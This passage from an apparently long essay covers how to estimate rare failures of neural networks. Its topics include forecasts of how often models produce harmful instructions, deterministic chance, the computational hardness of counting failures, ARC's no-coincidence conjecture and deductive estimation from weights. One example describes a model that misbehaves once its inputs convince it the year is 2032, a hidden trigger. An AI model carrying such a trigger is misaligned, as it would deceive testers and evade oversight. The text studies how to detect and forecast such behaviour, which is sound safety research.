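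A factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin, and the average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

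Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The probability of one exact sentence is only a stand-in for what a developer cares about, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. So in a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed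 one half.

These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a commercial model may receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues also did not study changes in the kind of query, and they note that adversaries may adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a later test on 7,725 queries (25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests). Estimates from a random 30% of these queries reliably forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. But if individual rewordings were split at random, almost all of the 309 requests would have had versions in both groups, so this would have been a test on new wordings more than on new requests.

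Forecasts like these combine knowledge of the mechanism with statistical inference. The forward pass gives the exact probability for each test query, but a forecast for queries nobody has run is still a generalisation from a sample.

### Ignorance and frequency

We have so far called the 0.1% a probability without explaining what that means if the weights and the initial state determine every run. Laplace thought that probabilities in a deterministic world reflect human ignorance.

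Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, turned this answer into a procedure for physics. Someone with partial knowledge should choose the probability distribution that fits what she knows and assumes as little as possible about the rest. Someone who knows nothing about the users of the 20-bit toy network should therefore treat all inputs as equally likely, which gives a failure rate of 0.098%. Jaynes held that such figures are the best estimates the available information allows, whether or not experiments agree with them.

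The objection is that the failures don't depend on what anyone believes. If the users' bits are 1 nine times out of ten, the toy network fails on 35% of requests, even if its owner reasonably estimated a different rate. Jaynes's view is consistent with this, because he was describing estimates. But it leaves out how often the network actually fails, which is what most people want to know from a failure rate. *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (de Canson, 2022) reports a similar thought from the philosophy of physics. Probabilities help explain why milk disperses in coffee, and many philosophers think they couldn't if they only described somebody's state of mind.

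On the frequency view, a probability is the share of actual cases in which an outcome occurs. The demon counts this share, and nothing about it is subjective. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, thinks the view's greatest flaw is that it cannot distinguish a real pattern from an accident. He imagines a universe where people make 10,000 draws from an urn of half red and half white balls, and by a fluke 90% are red. The frequency view puts the probability of red at 90%, although 500 more draws would most likely have produced about half red balls. He also imagines a country that has 200 presidents before it collapses, 20 of them named James. The share is 10%, but no process was producing presidents named James at that rate.

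A network's observed failure rate can depend on an accident of its inputs. Suppose a model fails 12 times in its first 10,000 answers because one customer keeps uploading the same corrupted file. The failure rate of 0.12% is correct for those answers but a poor guide to the next 10,000. A company that plans to double its customers wants a rate that would also hold for the new ones.

### Chance at a higher level

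Philosophers use the term objective chance for a probability that belongs to the world and guides rational expectations. Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world the only chances are 0 and 1. One of his arguments starts from the premise that someone who learns that an event has a 50% chance should be 50% confident in it, whatever else she knows about the past. But in a deterministic world, complete knowledge of the past and the laws of nature would make her certain either that the event will happen or that it won't. She can't be both certain and 50% confident, so the event can't have a 50% chance.

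Token sampling fits this argument exactly, because knowing the seed removes all doubt about the next token.

Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, replies that sciences such as biology can have probabilistic laws even if physics is deterministic, and that the probabilities in those laws do everything a chance should do. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give a mathematical version of this reply. In their example, the state of a system is a number between 0 and 1. At each step, a number up to ½ doubles, and any larger number s becomes 2 − 2s. Starting from 1/7, the system moves to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7, with no randomness.

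Suppose an observer records only an A when the number is at most ½ and a B when it is larger, and the history so far is A, A, B, B, A, B. Whatever letters have appeared, the starting numbers that fit them divide into two groups of equal total length on the line, one leading to A next and the other to B. So the system is not deterministic at the level of letters, and a chance of ½ for each letter is consistent with everything Schaffer requires. List and Pivato regard it as a category mistake to bring the exact number into a question about letters. They also accept that some higher-level probabilities describe only ignorance. Before two dice are thrown, the chance of a double one is 1/36. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, 1/36 describes only the ignorance of someone who can't see them.

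This reply is less convincing for digital networks than for dice. List and Pivato concede that higher-level chance would be little more than a curiosity if people could easily do without the higher level, and someone running a small model on their own machine can easily look up the seed. Even at the level of text, later tokens may stop being a matter of chance. Suppose the software accepts about four billion seeds, uses one for each answer, and chooses every token from two equally likely options. After 40 tokens, almost certainly only one seed fits the text so far, so the text, the weights and the prompt together determine every later token.

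Failure rates face a more serious difficulty. List and Pivato admit in a note that the A and B histories are compatible with many other sets of chances, and that they chose ½ because of the symmetry between the letters. Similarly, describing a service as "a customer asks something and the answer is right or wrong" allows the chance of a wrong answer to be between 0 and 1, but doesn't determine whether it is 0.1% or some other value.

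### The wheel of fortune

The method of arbitrary functions is an attempt to derive the probability itself from the mechanism. De Canson traces it to work by Johannes von Kries in 1886 and Henri Poincaré in 1896. The standard example is a wheel with alternating red and black sections of equal size. The speed of the spin determines where the wheel stops, and a slightly faster spin takes it one section further. The range of possible speeds is therefore divided into thin bands that alternately produce red and black.

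People spin the wheel at different speeds, and nobody knows the exact distribution of those speeds. But about half the spins will end on red as long as the distribution is smooth, meaning that neighbouring bands have roughly equal probability. Only a distribution that rises and falls in step with the bands gives a different result. Strevens calls the even mixture of bands microconstancy and the share of red-producing speeds in any small range the strike ratio. On this approach, a rate is objective if nearly all smooth distributions of starting conditions yield it. Such a rate also passes the test that the urn fluke failed, because another 500 spins would very probably give about half red.

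De Canson objects that the mathematics only turns one set of probabilities into another. Someone who starts with beliefs about the speeds gets beliefs about the colours, and someone who starts with frequencies gets frequencies. The wheel's mechanism doesn't create the probability or settle what it means. Strevens agrees that the mechanism only "almost" determines the result, and he adds facts about the speeds of actual spins over long series. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, instead adds the beliefs that a reasonable person could start from. Rosenthal tries to do without probabilities for the speeds. He defines the probability of red as the proportion of possible starting states that lead to it, provided the proportion is about the same in every region that is not too small.

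The objection seems right about where probability comes from, but it doesn't refute the mathematical result. A network's owner can use that result to find out whether the network's failure rate depends on details of the input distribution that she doesn't know.

### Testing networks for smoothness

Unlike the wheel, the toy network has failures concentrated in one region of the input space, because it fails when its first ten bits are all 1. If each bit is 1 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, the input distribution is still fairly smooth, since changing one bit of an input changes its probability by a factor of only 1.5. But the failure rate rises about sixfold, from 0.098% to 0.6%.

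A different network with the same 20 inputs might fail whenever the number of 1s is odd. Changing any single bit then turns a success into a failure or the reverse, so the failures are as evenly mixed as the red bands. If each bit is independently 1 half the time, this network fails on 50% of inputs. If each is 1 nine times out of ten, it fails on 49.4%. Someone who understood both mechanisms could predict which failure rate would stay nearly the same if the users changed, but she would still need information about the users to work out the first network's rate.

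A language model's random seeds are like the wheel. A good pseudo-random generator gives unrelated draws for neighbouring seeds, so the seeds that produce any given token are scattered evenly among the others. In the two-token example, almost any way of choosing seeds without regard to the outcome, such as reading the clock, will produce the second token about 26.9% of the time. The elicitation probability of a fixed prompt is therefore about as objective as the wheel's probability of one half.

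A failure rate over prompts passes the test only if the share of failures is about the same in every neighbourhood of similar prompts. Prompts don't meet this condition, because hard questions produce more failures than easy ones, and Jones and colleagues found that the risk is often concentrated in a few queries. The rate might still be stable if the mix of questions stayed the same and only the wording varied.

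*The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that changing only the formatting can move a model's benchmark accuracy by tens of points. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes an experiment on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Rewording only the correct answers raised accuracy by about 8% for a model with one billion parameters, and by about 14% for models with three and eight billion. The researchers used whichever rewording scored highest, so these figures show how much rewording can raise accuracy rather than its average effect. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

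Rankings of models can also change with a prompt's wording. *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how novel a model's output is, compares a prompt about an alien creature with five rewordings. Few pairs of wordings produced rankings similar enough to meet the benchmark's criterion for agreement. But each model gave only ten responses per wording, so sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement.

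A failure rate can be stable even when individual results are sensitive to wording. The wheel is extremely sensitive to speed, but its rate is stable because the changes from red to black cancel out. A network could likewise fail on one phrasing and succeed on the next while its overall rate stayed the same. But when a new format moves the whole score by tens of points, the changes are not cancelling out. *The Wording Effect* notes that standard benchmarks report accuracy as a single point estimate from one phrasing. Averaging over many phrasings would give a steadier figure, but it would describe real use only if users' phrasings were distributed in the same way. Often they aren't, because people copy prompts from one another and a single program may send the same template a million times. The wheel's guarantee of a stable rate does not hold for distributions this uneven.

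## When no method is known to be faster than running the model

Suppose a network's owner knows how often each input will arrive. This and the weights determine the failure rate, but she still has to calculate it. The argument that statistical descriptions are redundant depends on the weights giving her a faster way to do so than running the model. For some networks, no one knows a faster way, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

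### More inputs than anyone can run

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ prompts would remain. A trillion computers each running a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have run only about 4 × 10⁴¹.

Size alone doesn't rule out a shortcut, as the toy network that checks only ten bits showed. But other networks may use every bit.

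### A network that is easy to read but hard to count

Logical formulas can be used to build networks for which no method is known to be faster than running the model. For example, a formula might have three variables, a, b and c, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false), and three conditions, called clauses: "a or b", "not a, or c" and "not b, or not c". A solution is a choice of values that satisfies all three clauses.

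A small network can check whether an input is a solution. It uses the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which is usually called ReLU. Each clause has one internal unit, which outputs 1 if the input violates the clause and 0 otherwise:

- An input violates "a or b" only when both are 0, so the first unit computes ReLU(1 − a − b).
- An input violates "not a, or c" only when a is 1 and c is 0, so the second computes ReLU(a − c).
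- An input violates "not b, or not c" only when both are 1, so the third computes ReLU(b + c − 1).

A final unit subtracts the sum of these three from 1 and applies ReLU again. The network therefore outputs 1 for every solution and 0 for every other input.

This formula is small enough that its solutions can be counted by hand. If a is 1, the second clause forces c to be 1, and the third then forces b to be 0. If a is 0, the first clause forces b to be 1, and the third then forces c to be 0. Two of the eight inputs are solutions, so the average output is 25%.

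The same recipe works for any number of variables and clauses. With n variables there are 2ⁿ inputs, and if all are equally likely, the average output is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. If an output of 1 counts as a failure, the average output is also the failure rate. So a fast way to compute exact failure rates from weights would also be a fast way to count the solutions of any formula.

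"Fast" here means polynomial time. The number of steps may grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube, but may not double with every extra variable. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems in which a computer can quickly check any proposed solution. Counting the solutions of a formula is #P-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

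The owner of a large network of this kind knows what every unit does and why, and she could rebuild the network from the formula. But she has only half of a structural explanation, because she knows how the weights produce the behaviour but can't use that knowledge to work out the failure rate without running every case. The owner of the 50-unit MLP has the opposite problem, since he could compute every row of the table without understanding any of it.

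Sampling would still give a good estimate of the average output, but not the exact rate, and it doesn't help with very small rates. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the failure rate is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and any feasible sample will look the same as one from a formula with no solutions.

### Guarantees, circuits and loops

A network's owner may want to know whether it can fail at all before asking how often it fails. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that deciding whether some input makes a network output 1 is provably NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For this problem, the certificate is an input that makes the network output 1, and checking it takes a single run.

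For example, the formula network can output 1 only if its formula has a solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete once clauses can have three parts. With at most two parts per clause, as in the example above, deciding is easy, but counting the solutions remains #P-complete. So an owner could quickly learn that her network sometimes fails and still have no feasible way to find out exactly how often.

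The search for circuits has a similar problem. In interpretability, a circuit is a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour, and researchers often test a candidate by removing units and checking whether the output changes. Suppose a large network adds the output of a formula network to the result of another computation. Removing the formula network leaves every answer unchanged only if the formula has no solution, so a researcher would have to rule out every solution to be certain that the part never matters. In practice, researchers test the removal on a sample of inputs, which makes their claim that a part doesn't matter partly statistical.

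For a single forward pass, anyone with unlimited time could settle all these questions by running every input. But a model that runs in a loop with unlimited memory could carry out any computer program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Running a program that stops will eventually show that it does, but watching one run for a year doesn't show whether it will stop later. Real agents have limited memory, so Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they can have far too many possible states for anyone to check.

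Aaronson also expects that, under cryptographic assumptions, some networks have behaviour that nobody could find efficiently even with all the weights.

### Computational irreducibility

These results concern methods that must work for every network. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has a broader reason for doubting that shortcuts exist. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its result with much less work than going through its steps. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without tracing all the orbits in between.

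Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, studied grids of black and white cells as a simplified model of neural networks. Each cell gets its colour from its neighbours by one of two rules, and the choice of rule at each place and step plays the role of a weight. In one task, a pattern that starts from a single black cell had to survive for exactly 50 steps. The training procedure changed one rule choice at a time at random and discarded changes that made the result worse. It found many different solutions, most of them complicated patterns in which Wolfram could identify no timer. A person could build a simple solution by putting one instance of the second rule in the right place, but random changes normally didn't find it.

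In another test, a similar grid learned to approximate a simple numerical function after 50,000 random changes, again with no mechanism that Wolfram could recognise. He concludes that training picks out computations that happen to give the right results. He thinks researchers may find limited "pockets of computational reducibility" in a trained network, but can't expect a general account of what it does.

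The experiments are good evidence that training doesn't always find a readable solution when one exists. They are weaker evidence of irreducibility, because a computation can look messy in a picture and still have a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

Irreducibility also supports an argument against interpretability as a way of predicting advanced AI systems:

1. If a system is irreducible, no simplified model can give its future state without going through the steps in between.
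2. Ecosystems and brains are irreducible, because nobody can list their relevant features in advance, their parts interact in complex ways, and they can produce new kinds of states.
3. An advanced AI system that acts in an environment will have the same three features.

Therefore the most efficient way to predict what such a system will do in an environment is to run it there, and studying its internals is no faster.

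The first premise is true by definition, but it covers only complete predictions. Someone who wants to know whether a program's output is sorted doesn't need to know the whole output. The second premise rests on a poor record of prediction, which has possible causes other than irreducibility. Ecologists don't know the exact state of a forest and can't run the same forest twice. A network's owner can know the network's exact state and run it again, which also weakens the analogy in the third premise. A defender could answer that better data only speeds up the research and doesn't create a shortcut where none exists. That is fair, but it assumes there is no shortcut, which is the point in dispute.

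The conclusion is most convincing for agents, whose behaviour depends on websites, files and customers that the weights don't describe. It also doesn't support the argument that statistical descriptions are redundant, because if running a system is the best way to predict it, anyone who wants its failure rate will have to run it many times and count the failures.

### Trained networks are not worst cases

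One reply to the hardness results is that they describe the worst case. Finding solutions to logical formulas is NP-complete in general, but engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to do it for formulas with many thousands of variables. This works because formulas from real engineering problems tend to have structure that the solvers can exploit. Trained networks may have such structure too. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* takes roughly this position. ARC hopes that estimates computed from a network's weights can be at least as good as sampling for every network, which it calls the matching sampling principle, and expects them to be much better for trained networks.

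This may well be right for ordinary failure rates, but a prompt can reintroduce the hard counting problem if the model is capable enough. Suppose a language model reliably checks whether a list of values satisfies a formula. Someone can put a long formula in the prompt, follow it with random values, and ask how often the model will answer "yes". The exact answer is again the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, and being able to read the model's weights wouldn't make the solutions easier to count. The example shows that useful training doesn't make every question about a model easy, though hardly anyone needs to know this particular rate.

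The reply also depends on what training does to the weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that analysis of finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. Aaronson describes a related open problem that he learned from Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC. The problem is whether a short digest of the training process would always be enough to compute efficiently anything that can be computed efficiently from the full record.

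### Predictable averages

A second reply is that a network's average behaviour can be easy to predict even when its individual outputs aren't. Suppose a network computes a very complicated yes-or-no function of its first 99 input bits, then reverses the answer if the 100th bit is 1. For any setting of the first 99 bits, one value of the last bit gives "yes" and the other gives "no". So if the last bit is 1 half the time, independently of the others, we know, without understanding the function, that the network outputs "yes" exactly 50% of the time.

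Averages over many networks can also be easy to compute. A clause with three different variables rules out exactly one eighth of all inputs. For formulas built from 20 such clauses chosen independently at random, an average of (7/8)²⁰, or about 6.9%, of the inputs are solutions. This calculation takes one line of arithmetic, even though counting the solutions of a single long formula may be infeasible.

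But 6.9% is an average over formulas, and one particular formula could have far more solutions or none at all. The owner of a network usually cares about that network, so she needs to know whether it is typical. If its failure rate is very different from such an estimate, there may be a reason that somebody could identify, or there may be no reason.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks there is always a reason in mathematics. For example, if 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of π instead of the expected 10%, he would expect an explanation to exist, though not necessarily a proof. Neyman gave a precise version of this idea in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

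The conjecture concerns reversible circuits. These are arrangements of logic gates in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so that one could also run the circuit backwards. (Circuits in this sense have nothing to do with the circuits that interpretability researchers look for.) Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives C and a string of bits π, called the advice, such that:

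- For every C that has the property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no π makes V accept.

In other words, every circuit with this very surprising property has a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and nearly all random circuits have no such explanation.

To see how surprising the property is, take n = 20, so that the circuit has 60 bits. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs completely at random, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of producing an output that ends in 20 zeros. We would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is roughly e^(−2²⁰), or 10⁻⁴⁵⁵'³⁹¹. ARC suggests one way of generating random circuits, with n² layers of n gates, which allows at most about 10⁶⁹'⁶¹² different circuits for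 n = 20. So even someone who searched through all of them shouldn't expect to find one that has the property by luck.

Some circuits do have the property, however. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in 20 zeros into an output ending in 20 ones. The reason is obvious in this case, and according to the conjecture, every other circuit with the property also has it for some reason, though perhaps a much less obvious one.

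ARC deliberately chose a property that sampling can't settle. An earlier version of the conjecture used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check for that without any advice by trying a few random inputs. For P with n = 100, random inputs to a random circuit would produce a counterexample only about once in 10³⁰ tries.

### Why the conjecture allows exceptions

The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than it may look. Any formula can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit strings, x, y and z. The circuit leaves everything unchanged if x is a solution of the formula, and otherwise flips every bit of z. An input ending in n zeros then gives an output ending in n zeros only if x is a solution, so the circuit has the property P exactly when the formula has no solutions.

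If the conjecture said 100%, it would imply that every formula without solutions has a short proof that it has none. This is equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. With 99%, the verifier only has to find structure that random circuits lack and that could produce the property, without proving that the circuit has it.

For example, suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. This structure raises its chance of having the property from almost zero to about 1/e, or 37%. Such circuits are so rare that the verifier may accept all of them, even though about 63% lack the property. An accepted explanation is therefore a reason to think that a circuit may have the property, but the circuit can still lack it.

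### A version for neural networks

Reversible circuits aren't much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) found that the same question makes sense for networks with random weights only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Otherwise, a pattern across all inputs may look surprising when it isn't.

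Very wide random networks with ReLU fail this test. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the correlation between the network's responses to them rises to about 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It keeps approaching 1, so a deep network of this kind gives almost the same output for every input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, using an approximation for wide networks, that correlations shrink towards zero exactly when the nonlinear function averages to zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The S-shaped function tanh averages to zero because its positive and negative halves cancel out. ReLU also averages to zero if one subtracts 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from it. With this change, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

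In Aaronson's statement of the new conjecture, a network has 2n input bits and n outputs, and the surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. The Dunbar and Aaronson paper prints a version with only n input bits. In that version, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making all the outputs negative, so about 37% of random networks would have the property, too many for it to be a surprising coincidence. With 2n input bits, the chance that a random network has the property is as tiny as it is for reversible circuits.

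Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is true, it would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure in a network, which would make interpretability more feasible. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and people should expect to find them in AI models. Either result would be indirect evidence, because the conjecture compares surprising networks with random ones, and training is not designed to produce either kind.

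### Evidence on the conjecture

In a talk in October 2025, Aaronson said that he and Dunbar had not managed to settle the question. Their paper takes no side, but Aaronson is sceptical. He suspects that when a network has the surprising property, it may have it by default for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Neyman commented on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

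The evidence for the conjecture is limited. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits that have the property, and in each case the reason was obvious from the circuit, but larger circuits could be different. The researchers also proved a similar principle for random networks of points and lines, showing that if a network has far more triangles than chance would produce, a short piece of advice can show that it is unusual. Two other researchers extended this to larger polygons and to a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be interesting. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. If that assumption holds, the conjecture is easier to refute, because a counterexample to a stronger version would also refute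 the original.

The informal notes that awestover published as *refuting NCP* show how hard it is to find a suitable counterexample. They consider random formulas with so many clauses that they almost certainly have no solutions. Proofs that such a formula has no solutions, in the standard form, usually have to be exponentially long. But the absence of solutions isn't surprising, even if it seems to lack a short explanation. With 100 variables and 1,000 three-part clauses, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁻²⁸, so anyone would predict that there are none. The notes acknowledge problems of this kind and don't reach a refutation.

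A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle* raised Wolfram's objection that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and it's true". If an arbitrary program runs for exactly 100 steps, for example, there may be no further explanation. ARC replied that such facts aren't surprising enough to need a reason. Ten bits can pick out 1,024 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should be true by luck. The principle applies only to coincidences too unlikely to turn up by chance among all the cases someone could have picked. This explains why the principle doesn't cover the arbitrary program, but it doesn't establish that more extreme coincidences always have reasons.

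Even a proof of the conjecture would show only that a short explanation of a network exists, not how to find it, and ARC itself asks what use an explanation is if nobody can find it. ARC wants explanations that an algorithm can use to estimate a network's behaviour, even if humans can't understand them, and it expects that they may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

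## How statistics can be deduced from weights

Structure in a trained network is hard to find, but knowing it can make rare events much easier to estimate. ARC imagines a program that checks a model's outputs for signs of catastrophe. Suppose an engineer studies the program and finds that it raises an alarm only when three conditions hold. She also works out that, for the inputs she cares about, the conditions are independent and each holds once in a million runs, so the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who only ran the model would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one alarm. The engineer needs about three million runs to estimate the probability of each condition separately, and fewer if she can work out those probabilities from the weights.

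Her estimate depends on the three conditions being independent, though. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

In his talk *Low probability estimation*, on ARC's research, Hilton describes a more realistic case. A model behaves well until the documents in its input convince it that the year is 2032. Testers may never write documents that are convincing enough. But someone who looks inside the model might find three neurons that each check one detail, such as the president's name, and see that the model would misbehave if all three fired at once. They could then estimate how often all three would fire if the details varied at random, without having an input that causes the misbehavior.

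### Deductive and inductive estimates

Test runs can contribute to an estimate of this kind, but not as a sample. In ARC's example, a network takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a crude calculation from the weights suggests that its average output is 0. A researcher then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. She would report an average of 1 if she treated these runs as a sample, but using only deduction she has to report 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.01% for 20 bits. This is because she has learned only 100 of the numbers that make up the average, and nothing she knows about the network's structure connects them to the rest.

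Someone who had to bet on a network's behaviour should trust a sample over a deductive estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, accept that enough sampling evidence should override a deductive argument, and they expect good reasoning to use both. They study deduction by itself because they hope it will show why a network behaves as it does. As Hilton explains, someone who samples assumes that whatever made the output high on one input is also present in others, without identifying it. Someone making a deductive estimate may generalise from one input to another only if they can give the reason.

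If she had a reason to think that the network always outputs 1, such as a proof that its last layer's output doesn't depend on the input, the deductive estimate would also be 1. If she ran all 2ⁿ inputs, the two methods would give the same estimate even if she had no explanation for it.

How a tester chooses her inputs matters when she estimates by sampling, but not when she estimates by deduction. Sampling treats the tested inputs as representative, so a sample of English questions misleads her about Portuguese ones. A deductive estimate uses only the fact that these particular inputs gave these outputs, so it would be the same even if someone had picked the inputs to deceive her.

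An example from number theory shows that deduction can also give the better answer. ARC considers the average, over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), of a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose the values for 1,000 randomly chosen numbers add up to 40. The sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A deductive estimate starts from the guess that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the value for one number is unrelated to the values for others. The unsampled values are then expected to add up to zero, so the estimate is 40 divided by about a billion, which is practically zero. Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero as the range grows, so the 0.04 is almost certainly noise.

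### The presumption of independence

That guess about the unchecked numbers is an instance of a general rule. When someone wants the average of a product XY and knows the averages of X and Y but nothing about how the two are related, she should use

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y],

where E stands for the average. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. It is a default, which she should give up as soon as she notices a connection between X and Y.

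The main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a randomly chosen number in that range has about a 7.85% chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for 0.0785² of the numbers, which gives about 6,160 pairs.

But whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But if x isn't divisible by 3, x + 2 is more likely than usual to be divisible by 3, which reduces the chance by a quarter. Similar but smaller corrections apply for 5, 7 and every larger prime. All the corrections together raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,140. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

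The estimate can still be wrong. By chance, there may be slightly more or fewer pairs than expected, or somebody may have overlooked a connection between the numbers. An overlooked connection can cause an enormous error. For primes that differ by 1, the presumption of independence again gives about 6,160 pairs below a million. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because in any later pair of consecutive numbers, one is even and greater than 2. The probabilities in the calculation cover only chance, so they don't show whether a connection was overlooked.

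Neyman (2024) gives an everyday example of the problem in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a positive test result is ten times as likely for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. A second would raise it to about 9% if the tests were independent, but if the second test always gave the same result as the first, the probability would stay at about 1%.

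Multiplying probabilities as if events were independent also gives wrong answers for simple circuits. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, and each input is independently 1 half the time. Each condition is true a quarter of the time, so multiplying gives 1/16. The correct probability is 1/8, because both conditions depend on x₂ and the output is 1 whenever all three inputs are 1. In a circuit with more gates that Christiano and colleagues work through, the same method gives 30/64 instead of 2/8.

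Noticing more connections usually improves an estimate, but not always. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, but we don't know which, so our best estimate of their sum is 0. If we then prove that A is 1, our estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made our estimate worse. Likewise, a researcher who understands only part of a network can make a worse estimate after learning something true about it.

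Christiano and colleagues wanted a general algorithm that would take any set of arguments like these and return a sensible best guess. They listed six properties it should have, but knew of no algorithm that had them all. Their best attempt for circuits accepted advice about which connections to track, but it often returned probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

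The presumption of independence also lets us follow a whole distribution through a process. Christiano and colleagues imagine 15 balls that start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table and move in random directions. Nobody could calculate exactly how the joint distribution of all 15 changes as they collide, but if we treat the balls as independent, we can easily calculate how the possible positions of each one spread out. After 20 seconds each ball is almost equally likely to be on either half, so the chance that most are on the left is about 50%.

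In a neural network, the distribution changes from layer to layer instead of over time. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the distribution of the inputs and use it to calculate an approximate distribution for the first layer's activations. They then calculate each later layer's distribution from the one before, up to the output, without running the network on any inputs.

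A tiny network shows how this works. Its two inputs, X₁ and X₂, are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The network computes Y = ReLU(X₁) − ReLU(X₂) and outputs ReLU(Y). The task is to find the average output.

1. Each input is negative half the time, and ReLU then gives 0. The mean of ReLU(X) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399. The mean of its square is exactly ½, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399², or 0.341.
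2. Subtracting one such unit from another gives a mean of 0. The variances of independent quantities add up even when one subtracts them, so Y has a variance of 0.682 and a standard deviation of 0.826.
3. The mean of ReLU(Y) depends on the whole shape of Y's distribution, and so far we have only its mean and variance. The simplest option is to treat Y as Gaussian. Its standard deviation is 0.826 times that of X, so the mean of ReLU(Y) is 0.826 × 0.399, or 0.329.

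The first two steps are exact, but the third isn't. In a quarter of runs, X₁ is positive and X₂ is negative, and the output is X₁, which averages 0.798. In another quarter, both are positive, and the output averages 0.330. In all other runs, the output is zero. The true mean is therefore (0.798 + 0.330)/4, or about 0.282. Its exact value is 1/(2√π).

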